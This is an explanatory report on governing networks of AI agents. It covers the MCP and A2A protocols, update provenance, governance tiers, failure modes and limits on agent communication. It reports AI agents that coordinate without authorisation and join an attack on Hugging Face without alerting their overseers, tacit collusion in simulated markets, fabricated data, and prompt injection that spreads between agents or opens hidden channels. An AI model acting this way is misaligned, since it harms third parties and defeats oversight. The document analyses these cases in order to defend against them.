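# Governing networks of AI agents: communication limits, update provenance and coordination on open-source frameworks

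## What a network of AI agents consists of and where a rule can take hold

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a step, acts through tools, observes the result and repeats. Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when the actions or messages of one affect another, whether one company runs them all or their owners don't know each other. Companies use agents to write code, process documents and answer customers, and individuals use them for errands.

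Agents pass text to one another and install software that strangers wrote, so a fault in one agent can spread to many. Three kinds of measure aim to contain such faults: limits on which agents may communicate and in what form, verifiable records of where software or a model came from (its provenance), and agreements between projects and countries on the open-source software that many agents share. Any such measure must be applied through a component that somebody controls and that the agent cannot easily bypass.

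### The loop, the model and the framework

The agent loop has three steps. Suppose a factory asks an agent to find a cheaper source of air filters. The model writes a plan and a request to search a price list, the software around the model runs the search and returns the result, and the model revises its plan. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, uses this loop to define what counts as an agent, so a single question and answer does not qualify. The report says that an agent "plans" when it produces output that would look like planning if it came from a person, and makes no claim about the process inside.

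The model in an agent only produces output. Reid and colleagues divide the software around it into a harness, which runs the loop and turns the model's output into actions, and a scaffold, which supplies tools, memory and other services. An agent framework is a reusable package of this software.

Anyone writing a rule has to choose which side of that line to put it on. The model has to interpret an instruction never to spend more than $5,000, and Reid and colleagues list the gap between what people mean by an instruction and how an agent interprets it as a risk factor in multi-agent systems. A checkpoint in the harness can hold every payment above $5,000 until a person approves it. This works whatever the model outputs, provided the agent has no other way to pay.

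OpenClaw is an open-source framework, so anyone may copy it, change it and run agents on it. Its developers designed it to pursue open-ended requests with considerable autonomy. A private user can install it without clearance from a risk department and can also remove the checkpoint.

### How one agent reaches another

The simplest way for agents to communicate is to message each other directly. Some coding products let one agent start several workers and give each part of the job, and the framework carries the messages between them.

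Agents can also affect each other without exchanging any message. Two assistants that work for different employees may edit the same calendar, document or codebase, and each then acts on what the other left there. A communication limit that covers only messages misses this route entirely. It may also be the commoner one inside companies at present: the industry representatives whom Reid and colleagues consulted in mid-2026 had plenty of agents but had rarely connected them on purpose. (The consultation covered a selection of firms, and the practice is changing quickly.)

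Agents increasingly connect across separate products through protocols, shared formats that avoid the need for special code for each pairing. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects an agent to tools and data. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* explains that MCP was needed because every new data source required its own custom implementation.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) sets out three roles: host, client and server. The host is the application in which the agent runs. It opens a separate client for each server, which is a program that offers tools or data. Typically, the client requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, description and expected inputs. The model picks a tool, the client sends the call, and the result comes back to the model. The host controls which connections exist and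 enforces the user's consent. It also keeps the servers apart, so that no server receives the whole conversation or has access to another server. The separation is incomplete because the same model can read results from all the servers, and text from one server can then influence what the model sends to another.

The current specification, published on 28 July 2026, makes MCP traffic easier to police at a gateway, a point through which messages must pass and where they can be checked, logged or blocked. Each request over the web must now carry the method and the name of the tool in its header (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so a gateway can refuse every call to a payment tool without reading the message body. The payment amount is in the body, and a gateway that reads only headers will see it only if the server's developer has marked that field to be copied into a header, an option in Model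 Context Protocol's draft specification for tools. A server that the client launches on the same machine may use no web headers.

The same draft recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call. It uses the standards term "SHOULD", which is weaker than "MUST", and leaves developers free to build any kind of user interaction. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) presents this as typical of MCP, whose designers acknowledge safety and privacy risks but leave downstream developers and end users to deal with them.

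The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, connects independent agents. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) describes how an agent publishes an agent card, a structured description of what it can do and how to reach it, which another agent reads before delegating a task. The foundation counts four objects in the standard: the card, the task (with an identifier and a state), the messages, and the artifact, which is whatever the task produced. A2A's designers assumed that the agent at the other end is opaque. Its tools, memory, model and internal plan stay hidden, so a company can check the card and inspect the artifact but sees very little of what happens in between. Since version 1.0, released in March 2026, a card can carry a signature, a cryptographic mark that ties it to the holder of a certain key. The signature helps guard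 against impostors but is not evidence of how the agent will behave.

The Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the Linux Foundation, now hosts both protocols. Anthropic donated MCP in December 2025, and A2A moved there in August 2026. In Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the foundation put its membership at more than 250 organisations, up from fewer than 40 at launch. Bucknall and colleagues found that only the eight top-tier members (Amazon's cloud division, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) appoint a board member each, that the next tier shares a single seat and that the remaining tiers have none.

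Technical control of MCP is narrower still. Six core maintainers share it, under two lead maintainers who hold ultimate authority for life. Soria Parra and Delimarsky sign *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026) as the leads. The foundation promises governance that no single participant controls, which fairly describes its board but fits MCP itself less well.

These people control how quickly a new safety requirement could enter the protocol. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) announces two specification releases a year, the next on 30 March 2027, with each closed to new features two and a half months beforehand. Nobody is obliged to follow the specification, so a requirement takes effect only in software whose developers adopt it.

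### What can change in a running agent

An agent that behaved well last week may be running on different parts today. Six of its parts can change separately, and different people can change them.

- *Model weights* are the numbers that training produces. The model developer changes them, and where the developer also runs the model, the deployer (the person or organisation that runs the agent and sets its permissions) may get a new version without installing anything. Because developers update models so often, Bucknall and colleagues expect the weaknesses open to attackers to shift within months, though an update can also remove some.
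- *Framework code* comes from the framework's maintainers, and so do its flaws. In April 2026 OX Security disclosed that MCP's official development kits pass a launch command from a settings file to the operating system without validating it. Every server that uses the kits inherits this behaviour. Anthropic replied that MCP treats those settings as trusted and that safeguards are the job of the host application's developer.
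- *Skills* are add-ons, made of instructions or code, that give an agent a new ability. Agents and deployers download them, like tool servers, from registries, which are public or private stores. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark went through 15 versions before its publisher slipped in code that copied messages to an outside address.
- *Tool descriptions* come from the server each time a client asks for the list, and the list may change over time. With a remote server the deployer installs nothing, so the change passes unreviewed unless the client compares the new list with the old one. MCP's specification does require clients to distrust a server's annotations about its tools unless they trust the server.
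- *Standing instructions* are the text that the model receives with every task. The deployer writes some of it. Some may come from a file such as AGENTS.md, in which the developers of a software project set out their conventions for agents, and then anyone who can edit the project can edit the instructions.
- *Memory* holds what the agent keeps from earlier work and reads back later. Other agents' errors can end up in it. Reid and colleagues describe how one agent's fabrication enters a shared record and other agents start to treat it as fact.

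Signatures and version numbers suit weights, framework code and skills, because each of these has a publisher and a release. Memory has no publisher or release, and an agent whose files were all verified in the morning can behave differently by evening because of something it read and stored in memory that day.

### Three tiers of governance

How much a deployer can do about other agents depends on who runs them. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three governance tiers, based on whichever two agents in the system have the fewest rules in common.

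Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as in a help-desk system where one agent sorts the staff's IT tickets and passes them to other in-house agents. Without anyone else's consent, the deployer can cut any agent's permissions, impose a fixed format on all messages or roll the whole system back to an earlier state.

Federated governance covers several organisations whose agents work under agreed rules. The participants may negotiate the rules themselves, or a platform may set them as a condition of entry. Reid and colleagues give the example of a procurement agent that negotiates with a supplier's fulfilment agent under a standing agreement. The company Pactum already runs agents that negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, though humans still negotiate on the suppliers' behalf. The deployer keeps full control of its own agent but cannot inspect the other agent's design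 or logs, or cancel a binding order unilaterally. The parties to the agreement and whoever operates the shared infrastructure govern what passes between the agents.

In open environments, no single authority governs all the agents. A shop's service agent works in such an environment when it deals with the agents of customers it cannot identify. The shop can restrict its own agent and verify what that agent receives. Beyond that, it depends on voluntary standards and public infrastructure that others build.

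Reid and colleagues hold that an organisation enters a tier by choosing to operate there, but their own warning suggests that it can also do so by accident. If one customer sends an OpenClaw agent to a service designed for human customers, the system gains an outside agent, and a deployer who still thinks of it as in-house will have the wrong controls in place.

The tiers also describe only the deployer's control over the agents at the other end of an exchange. A company that governs every agent in its system may still rent the model from a vendor (Reid and colleagues regard the two as jointly deploying one agent), take the framework from its maintainers and download skills from a registry. Its control over messages decreases with each tier, but its control over updates is only partial even in the first.

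### One order and its control points

Suppose the factory's purchasing agent orders 400 filters from a supplier's agent on a trading platform whose rules both companies have accepted. The table traces the order from the factory's instruction to the resulting record.

| Step | Rule that could apply | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| The factory sets the task | Spending ceiling, approved suppliers, smallest workable set of permissions | Deployer (the factory) |
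| The model plans the purchase | Training and testing before release | Model developer |
| The framework turns the plan into actions | Human approval above a set sum, logging | Framework maintainer for the default, deployer for the setting |
| The agent downloads a price-comparison tool | Screening, signatures, removal of bad versions | Registry |
| The agent calls the tool through MCP | Consent for each connection, blocking by tool name | Developer of the host application, and the deployer who configures it or runs a gateway |
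| The agent reads the supplier's card and sends the order through A2A | Signature check, fixed message format, list of permitted participants | Deployer for the check, platform for the format and the list |
| The supplier's agent accepts | Limits on what it may promise | Supplier, as deployer of its own agent |
| The purchasing agent stores the outcome | Separation of verified facts from unverified ones | Deployer |

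A control point is a place where somebody could act, but at some control points little is done. MCP's official registry relies on community moderation, and Bucknall and colleagues report that its maintainers have put off source-code scanning and defences against poisoned tools until later versions. For now the factory has to do those checks itself or do without the tool.

The factory cannot see what happens to an order after it reaches the supplier. The platform can require every order to contain a deadline, but Reid and colleagues point out that two companies may attach different meanings to the same field. If the factory means the day the filters arrive and the supplier means the day they leave the warehouse, both agents will proceed and neither will report an error. A gateway cannot catch this mismatch because the message is valid. The two companies need to define the field in their agreement.

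Responsibility is harder to establish. If the agent orders 4,000 filters by mistake, the records may show that it had technical permission to order. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, argue that current protocols cannot establish who is legally responsible for an agent, or whether anyone validly gave it the authority it used. They advocate a legal registry for agents, so they have a solution to promote, but their description of the protocols seems right, since neither an A2A card nor an MCP request settles a question of law. An agent ID, a verifiable identifier that links a running agent to its deployer, would at least let the supplier contact the deployer.

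If the factory had found the supplier on the open web, no platform would set the message format or decide who may take part. The factory could still check the signature on the card, and it would keep its spending ceiling and approval checkpoint, but it would have to accept everything else about the supplier's agent.

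## Identifying the failure a measure is meant to prevent

Suppose the factory finds that it has paid too much for its filters. The agents of two suppliers may have settled into keeping the price high, an instruction on a web page may have steered the purchasing agent towards one seller, or the price list that every buyer consults may have contained an accidental error. The invoice looks the same in each case, but the remedy differs. A signature on the supplier's agent card would have proved who the supplier was, but it would not have lowered the price.

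Choosing a measure starts with identifying the failure it is meant to prevent, and four kinds matter most in networks of agents. Unplanned coordination occurs when agents act together although nobody asked them to. Collusion is coordination that benefits the participants or their owners at the expense of a third party, such as a customer. A harmful instruction spreads when an agent obeys it and also passes it on. An error cascades when one mistake causes others without any bad intent. An incident can combine several of these failures.

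### Coordination that nobody planned

A language model's output depends on its input, so a model that is shown other agents' choices may follow the majority. Its own choice then adds to the majority that the next agent sees. A small lead for one option can grow this way until almost every agent has adopted it.

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes a simulation of this effect published in *Science Advances*. The researchers asked each agent to choose between two meaningless options, and groups converged even though agents were neither told to agree nor rewarded for it. The largest group that could still reach agreement ranged from about 30 agents to about 1,000 across the ten models tested. A cap on group size that prevents convergence with one model may therefore fail after the deployer switches to another. But an agent loses nothing by following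 the crowd on a meaningless choice, so the experiment is weak evidence that agents would follow one another into something harmful.

Stronger evidence comes from an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a very hard cybersecurity test and meant each of them to work alone. According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation*, about 1,200 agents made contact through shared infrastructure and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and software. OpenAI and an outside team from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risk, investigated and found no agent that had alerted OpenAI. The details are less certain than the outline, because the outside team had six days, covered a narrow part of the episode and relied on AI agents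 to read the material.

OpenAI owned every agent in this case, which puts it in the governance tier where a deployer has the most control. It had decided that the agents should not communicate, but it lacked a barrier that enforced this decision.

Nobody at OpenAI planned the attack, but the company had trained its models to cooperate. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports OpenAI researcher Noam Brown's explanation that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools for messaging and encourages them to reach objectives together. A deployer who wants agents to stay apart should ask the model's developer about such training, because testing one agent alone would probably not reveal the habit of cooperating.

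### Moltbook and the appearance of a society

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum where AI agents post, comment and vote, opened in January 2026. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) reports the platform's own count of more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February. De Mooy (2026), in *The Governance Gap That Moltbook Reveals and OpenAI Just Made Urgent*, puts the figure at more than 2.8 million by late February. By then, agents had posted about morality, Star Trek and a religion called Crustafarianism. If those agents had organised themselves, Moltbook would be by far the largest case of unplanned coordination in real use.

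Most of it looks less substantial on inspection, starting with the membership. In *Form Without Function*, Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days and counted 120,811 accounts that had posted anything. De Mooy cites an analysis by Jing Wang that found 88 agents for every human owner. Some of the "agents" may have been people, since anyone with an API key (a code that gives software access to a service) could post in the name of any registered agent, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026). The paper also recounts how Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, traced several of the most viral screenshots behind the international headlines to human marketing accounts or to posts that had never existed on the platform.

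The accounts also did little that resembled conversation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 91.4% of authors never returned to a thread they had started, and that in 85.6% of conversations no reply received a reply. Reciprocity, the share of interactions that went both ways, was 3.3%, against 22–60% on human platforms. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) likewise describes engagement as fast but shallow, with much templated and duplicated text, and *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that taking part did not make agents adapt to one another. However, an earlier analysis of more than 150,000 Moltbook agents, by Lin and colleagues, concluded that they had formed communities around themes without human help. Zerhoudi and colleagues found every topic in roughly equal proportions in 92.5% of the communities, so it is unclear how the themes distinguished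 one community from another.

A shared instruction file coordinated the agents' behaviour on Moltbook. Most agents arrived through OpenClaw, which runs a list of recurring tasks every 30 minutes by default. The Moltbook skill added a task to this list, which was to fetch instructions from Moltbook's server and follow them. Zerhoudi and colleagues used 41 archived copies of the platform's instruction files to date six changes and compared activity before and after each one. A redesign at the start of March halved daily posts. Rate limits and content filters changed behaviour at once, while advice such as "upvote good posts" had no visible effect until the platform made it an explicit step in the checklist. The comparison has no control group, so other factors may have contributed to any of these shifts.

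Agents that follow the same file can look as if they had agreed among themselves, and limiting their messages would not change that. Anyone who can edit the file can redirect all of them within half an hour. To tell shared instructions from agreement between agents, an operator can cut a few agents off from the rest, leave their instructions unchanged, and check whether they still behave like the others.

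De Mooy accepts that Moltbook was not a real society but argues that the way its designers arranged the interaction still caused harm. One of her examples seems weak. Researchers at Wiz, a security company, found 1.5 million API keys exposed in Moltbook's infrastructure, but that was a server security failure and would have been one even if no agent had ever read another's post. Her case is stronger on moderation, because a platform that relies on agents to moderate each other may get no moderation. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that credentials and discussions of attacks stayed on the site because the votes that should have buried them hardly worked. Only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments received a downvote.

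Moltbook's agents also had no memory between sessions. De Mooy points out that OpenClaw's architecture supports such memory, so the absence of real coordination in early 2026 is a poor guide to whether agents will coordinate on later platforms.

### Collusion against third parties

Sellers can collude without an agreement. Each one watches the others' prices, finds that cutting its own leads them to cut theirs, and keeps its price high. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) cites Germany's fuel market, where pricing algorithms began to react to one another and prices rose without any explicit coordination. The algorithms were in real use, but they were an older kind of software than language models. The article is an opinion piece and gives no figure for the price rise.

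The evidence for language models comes from simulated markets. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) tested whether a written instruction not to collude would stop agents from colluding. They built on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues (a different group from the one that studied Moltbook). Two agents each run a firm, and both firms can make two products. The market follows the Cournot model, in which firms choose quantities and the total quantity sets the price. The agents cannot send each other messages. Each sees up to 30 past rounds of prices, quantities, profits and market shares, and keeps notes for itself.

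In the 2024 experiment, two firms can earn more by dividing the market. The price of each product is 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total that both firms make of it. One firm can make product A for 40 a unit and product B for 50, and the other firm has the reverse costs. If each firm chooses its most profitable response to the other's output, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for 63.33, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes only its cheaper product and produces 60 units, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800. Buyers then pay more, although nothing has passed between the firms except public market data.

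Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this market 90 times under each of three conditions. In half the runs both firms used the same model (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and in the other half they used two different ones. They graded each run from 0 to 4 ("severe") by how far the firms specialised and how far a single firm dominated each product, compared with the competitive benchmark.

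| Condition | What the agents received | Mean grade | Severe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned | A goal of maximising profit | 3.10 | 50.0% |
| Written prohibition | The same goal and a fixed text that forbids collusion and market division | 3.02 | 44.4% |
| Enforced rules | The same goal and a notice of their status each round, backed by warnings, fines and suspensions | 1.82 | 5.6% |

The written prohibition made no reliable difference. The mean grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 with Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with GPT-5 Mini. Under enforcement, a program with no language model watched the public data, and a second component imposed penalties from a published list. They acted in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 427 fines, so in most runs the agents had begun to divide the market before the penalties pushed them back. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as identical ones,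 so this experiment does not support buying from two vendors to prevent collusion.

The researchers state the condition for deterrence as *pS* ≥ Δ*π*, where *p* is the probability that the evidence triggers a penalty, *S* is the expected loss from that penalty, and Δ*π* is the extra profit per round from colluding. In the worked example, the extra profit is about 356, so if the monitor catches half the cases, the expected loss has to be at least 711. A prohibition with no penalty leaves *S* at zero, so it fails the condition however well it is drafted.

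The result deserves some caution, partly because the researchers were testing their own framework. They graded the runs on the same two quantities the monitor penalised, specialisation and market concentration, so agents could improve their grade simply by avoiding what it penalised. The researchers acknowledge that fixed thresholds invite gaming. A severe grade also does not prove that buyers paid more. In the 2024 experiment, firms often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. The price formula above gives a price of 57.50 for 85 units, which is below the competitive price. Total profit did fall under enforcement, from 79,829 to 66,815, but the fines account for an unknown part of that drop.

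The experiment supports fairly well the narrower conclusion that agents can divide a market without a communication channel, and that telling them not to does not reliably stop them. It is an open question whether they intend to collude. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite work by Abada and Lambin, who traced some collusion-like patterns in simpler learning algorithms to imperfect exploration. Intent may matter to a court, but a buyer facing the higher price loses the same amount either way.

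### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

A model receives its deployer's instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, so someone who writes an instruction into an email or a web page may get an agent to follow it. If that person also instructs the agent to copy the text into whatever it sends next, each agent that obeys passes the instruction on.

*Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a review of 15 academic designs for trading with language-model agents, describes two demonstrations of attacks that spread from agent to agent through text. In Morris II, researchers planted a text in an email, and each email assistant that processed it leaked data and forwarded the text to the next. Prompt Infection did the same among the agents of a single multi-agent system. The review also cites an experiment in which attacks through agents' messages caused code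 to run in 58–90% of trials. Ten of the 15 trading designs pass free text between agents, which is the channel such an attack needs.

Whether an instruction dies out or takes over depends on two numbers: how many other agents each compromised agent writes to, and what share of the recipients obey. Their product is the number of new cases per case, as in an epidemic. Suppose an agent writes to ten others and 30% obey. Each case then produces three more, and the fifth step alone adds 243. A filter that halves the success rate to 15% brings the figure down to 1.5, so the instruction still spreads, only more slowly. With the filter and a limit of five recipients the figure is 0.75, and the outbreak fades. (This assumes that the instruction keeps reaching agents it has not reached before. In a small closed group it runs out of them.)

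One reason to limit contact rather than rely on filters alone is that a deployer can set the number of recipients but can only estimate how often attacks will succeed. Such estimates have also proved unreliable over time. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* cites tests in which attackers who adapted to the defence got past 12 published defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

Self-spreading instructions have been well demonstrated in the laboratory, but so far there is much less evidence of them in real use. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) reports a finding by Manik that 18.4% of Moltbook posts contained language that induces action. Nobody has shown how many agents acted on those posts or passed the instructions on, and long chains seem unlikely in a forum where most replies went unanswered. De Mooy does report malicious agent personas that recruit other agents into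 cryptocurrency scams through ClawHub, a marketplace for OpenClaw skills, but there the harm spreads through downloads rather than messages. Deployers whose agents exchange free text still have reason to act on the laboratory results, because the weakness is in how the model handles text and does not depend on the test setting.

### Errors that cascade

An error can pass down a chain of agents, like the fabrication in a shared record that Reid and colleagues describe. Adding agents to check the work helps little if they make the same mistakes. Five checkers that each miss 10% of errors would together miss one in 100,000 if their mistakes were independent. If all five run on the same model and consult the same record, they will tend to miss the same errors, and may together miss close to 10%.

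An error in a source that many agents read reaches them all at once, without having to pass from one agent to another. Fourteen of the 15 designs in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* read news. The danger is older than language models. In 2013 hackers posted a false report from the Associated Press's Twitter account, and share prices dropped within minutes. The review also cites an experiment on systems that look up documents before they answer, in which planting five passages per question produced the attacker's answer 90% of the time. Those errors were planted deliberately, but an honest mistake in a price feed would reach the agents by the same route. The review points out that detecting and isolating compromised agents does not help here, because the agents that receive the error are working correctly from bad information. The remedy is to record where the information came from and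 compare it with other sources.

A cascade can also start from agents' reactions to each other. Fernández Ashman and colleagues recount how automated trading systems reacted to one another in the Flash Crash of 2010, and the market lost nearly a trillion dollars in value within minutes. This is the largest real case of any of the four failures, though it involved simple trading programs. A program that sells when prices fall protects its owner as long as few others do the same. When many do, each sale lowers the price further and triggers more sales. The speed of this feedback loop matters as much as the loop itself, because people have no time to step in unless something forces a pause.

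### Whether the group is a danger of its own

Companies test AI models mostly one at a time, but Bariach and Law (2026) argue in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* that more is needed. They imagine a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning of whales. Ninety turn back, and the other ten keep fishing and return with a full catch. The ninety captains did nothing wrong, but the ten profited by staying out, so fewer may turn back next time. Bariach and Law conclude that well-behaved agents do not necessarily behave well as a collective, and that no open environment will contain only well-behaved agents anyway. People have law and reputation to support restraint, but agents so far have neither.

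The story is a thought experiment, but two sets of simulations provide some evidence for its mechanism. Fernández Ashman and colleagues mention simulations in which language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a water supply and used it up faster through their interactions, until the system collapsed. De Mooy cites a Stanford study in which models that competed for engagement produced much more disinformation, even when instructed to be truthful.

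A sceptic can reply that most of the dramatic cases result from faults engineers already know. Moltbook's exposed keys were a security lapse. A self-spreading instruction works only because a single agent can mistake an email for an order. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had access to infrastructure that should not have connected them, and an agent willing to break into an outside company is flawed even when it acts alone. Failures inside ordinary multi-agent products often look mundane too. In a study summarised by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, Cemri and colleagues annotated more than 1,600 records of such systems at work and sorted the failures into 14 types, many of which concern badly specified tasks or missing checks on the result.

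The Hugging Face case partly supports this reply. Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the outside investigators, told Axios that securing test environments is by itself a "losing battle", because more capable agents with the same motivations will look for other vulnerabilities (Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*). That is an argument for repairing the agents, which still means treating one model at a time. But Axios also reports that one agent that recognised the attack as out of scope gave "peers doing it" as one of its reasons to continue. This is some evidence that the group made the agent more willing to continue, although a model's stated reasons are not always the real causes of its output, and nobody has shown that this agent would have stopped if it had been alone.

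One can test the dispute by asking whether each agent would still cause harm if it ran alone, with the same instructions and no software flaws. An agent that obeys a hostile email would, and the network only determines how many others follow. The firms in the simulated market would not, because each pursues profit as instructed and a single firm has nobody to divide a market with. The trading programs of 2010 mostly would not either. So the sceptic seems right about spreading instructions and much of the Hugging Face incident, but wrong about collusion and mutual reaction, where the harm comes from how the agents combine.

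Where the sceptic is right and the fault lies in a single agent, the deployer should repair that agent first. The repair needs nobody else's consent and protects the agent in every network it joins. But a shop that repairs its own agent still has to deal with other people's agents, which it cannot repair. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) contrasts the OpenAI agents, a single population with a single owner, with agents that belong to many people and organisations and will routinely bargain with one another. He calls the question of whether a single model behaves well "the wrong size" for that setting.

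The table divides unplanned coordination and cascading errors by route, because the route determines which measures have any effect. "Could not" means that the measure does not prevent the failure by itself, though it may still help to trace it afterwards. Some entries are inferred from the mechanism, not tested. For example, nobody in the market experiment tried giving the firms less information about each other.

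| Failure | Measures that could affect it | Measures that could not |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned coordination through messages or shared storage | Barriers that close every shared channel, limits on who may contact whom, monitoring for joint activity | An instruction to work alone, agent IDs, signatures on updates |
| Identical behaviour from a shared instruction file | Review of each change to the file, control over who can edit it, rate limits that the platform enforces | Limits on messages between agents |
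| Collusion through public market data | Monitoring of outcomes with penalties, less detailed or later publication of rivals' figures | A written prohibition without penalties, a ban on messages, models from different vendors, provenance checks |
| Harmful instructions that spread | Fewer recipients per agent, fixed message formats, narrow permissions, isolation of compromised agents | Proof of the sender's identity (a genuine agent can forward a harmful text), a filter alone where each agent writes to many others |
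| An error passed down a chain | Checks against the original source, labels for unverified claims, human approval before costly actions | Signatures on software, extra checkers that share the same model and data |
| An error in a shared source | Records of where data came from, comparison of independent sources | Isolation of compromised agents, limits on messages |
| Rapid mutual reaction | Forced pauses, limits on the size and speed of actions | Testing agents one at a time, agent IDs, provenance checks |

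## Choosing a limit on communication between agents

A limit on communication can slow the spread of a harmful instruction or keep agents from organising, but only if something enforces it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) distinguishes voluntary compliance, in which an agent chooses whether to consult the checking software, from enforced compliance, in which no action runs until it has passed the check. OpenAI intended the agents that attacked Hugging Face to work alone, but nothing in their shared infrastructure enforced this.

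The table lists seven limits, roughly from strictest to loosest, and shows who can impose each one. Closing or licensing a platform comes last because it acts on the place where agents meet rather than on the agents themselves.

| Limit | One organisation runs every agent | Several organisations under an agreement | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full isolation | Deployer | Deployer by withdrawing its agent, platform by suspending one | Deployer, for its own agent |
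| List of permitted counterparties | Deployer | Platform for all members, deployer for a shorter list of its own | Deployer, for its own agent |
| Gateway that checks messages | Deployer | Platform for messages between members, deployer for its own agent's actions | Deployer, at its own boundary |
| Separate channel for agents | Deployer | Platform | Each online service, for the traffic it receives |
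| Cap on contacts or message rates | Deployer | Platform or deployer | Deployer for what it sends, service for what it accepts |
| Required form of message | Deployer | Platform, by rejecting anything else | Deployer, by refusing messages in other forms |
| Closing or licensing agent-only platforms | Deployer, by blocking the site | Members, by agreeing to stay away | A government, or the platform's operator |

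### Full isolation

An isolated agent can't send anything to other agents or read anything they have written. To enforce this, the deployer runs each agent in its own sandbox (a closed-off computing environment), gives it separate storage and memory, and blocks network connections between the sandboxes.

Shared storage is easy to overlook when limiting communication between agents. Reid and colleagues describe an episode in the AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital environment. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and told another agent, Claude Sonnet, to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed, and four of them searched for it for four days while people kept telling them it didn't exist.

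Memory causes a similar problem after an incident. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026), a survey of research on keeping agents apart, describes an attack called Trojan Hippo, in which an entry planted in shared memory is used to leak data later. The survey also warns that returning a system to a safe state is much harder when agents share memory. A deployer who cuts the connections after an attack therefore also has to clean what the agents have stored.

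An agent may also open a channel the deployer never planned. Researchers at Zenity Labs, a security company, planted an instruction that led an OpenClaw agent to create a new chat integration and accept messages from the attackers' bot over Telegram. A block on new channels has to run outside the agent, in software the agent has no permission to change.

Isolation stops agents from coordinating in unplanned ways and passing instructions to each other. It doesn't fix each agent's own faults, and a hostile web page can still mislead an isolated agent that can browse. *Recommendations for Securing and Promoting AI Agents* (Hayum, Egan and Withers, 2026) treats isolation as good practice and counts it among ten factors that determine how secure a deployment is. The paper is a submission to CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards.

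Isolation suits agents that don't need one another, such as those taking a test or processing separate insurance claims. For other work, isolation removes the reason for having several agents. In some of those cases the deployer may not need an agent at all, and Reid and colleagues suggest first checking whether a fixed sequence of model calls would be enough.

### A list of permitted counterparties

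An allowlist names the only agents that a given agent may contact. A firewall, the host application or the platform enforces it by refusing every other connection. For example, the factory could let its purchasing agent contact only twelve approved suppliers.

Reid and colleagues include such lists among the controls that a shared platform can impose, and they cite AIUC-1, a voluntary standard for AI agents. They also recommend treating any web address that a counterparty supplies as information, never as a place to connect to, because connecting to it would let the counterparty extend the list. In an open environment, the list covers only the deployer's own agent. Such a list may suit a company that buys from known suppliers, but a shop that serves the public can't list its customers in advance.

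The list blocks agents that aren't on it but does little about a permitted agent that starts behaving badly. Because A2A keeps the model behind a supplier's agent hidden, the supplier could replace the model without any change to the factory's list.

An outsider can also send a request through an insider. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem. An agent without permission asks one that has it, and the second agent complies because the request looks legitimate. Language models are especially prone to this because developers rarely train them to question the authority of whoever gives an instruction. Reid and colleagues propose giving each agent in a chain narrower authority than the one before, and rechecking that authority at each sensitive action.

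US law may eventually restrict such lists on large platforms. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), Senator Mark Warner released a draft bill on 29 June 2026 that would protect against platforms restricting access for competitors' agents. He had not introduced it in Congress by 1 July. The bill seems aimed at platforms that shut out rivals, not at companies that limit whom their own agents may contact. Still, a platform that blocks agents for security reasons would be wise to record those reasons.

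### A gateway that checks messages

Whether a message is a breach can depend on what the sending agent has already done. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a financial firm in which one agent advises companies on deals and another trades shares. The firm has an information barrier, a rule that keeps confidential deal data away from traders. The advisory agent may delegate ordinary work to the trading agent, but not after it has read about a pending deal. A list of permitted counterparties would either allow the delegation in both cases or block it in both, because the list does not include the agent's earlier actions.

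A gateway can apply what Kaptein and colleagues call a runtime policy, a rule that depends on the agent's earlier actions. They write it as a function

π(*A*, *P*, *s*\*, Σ),

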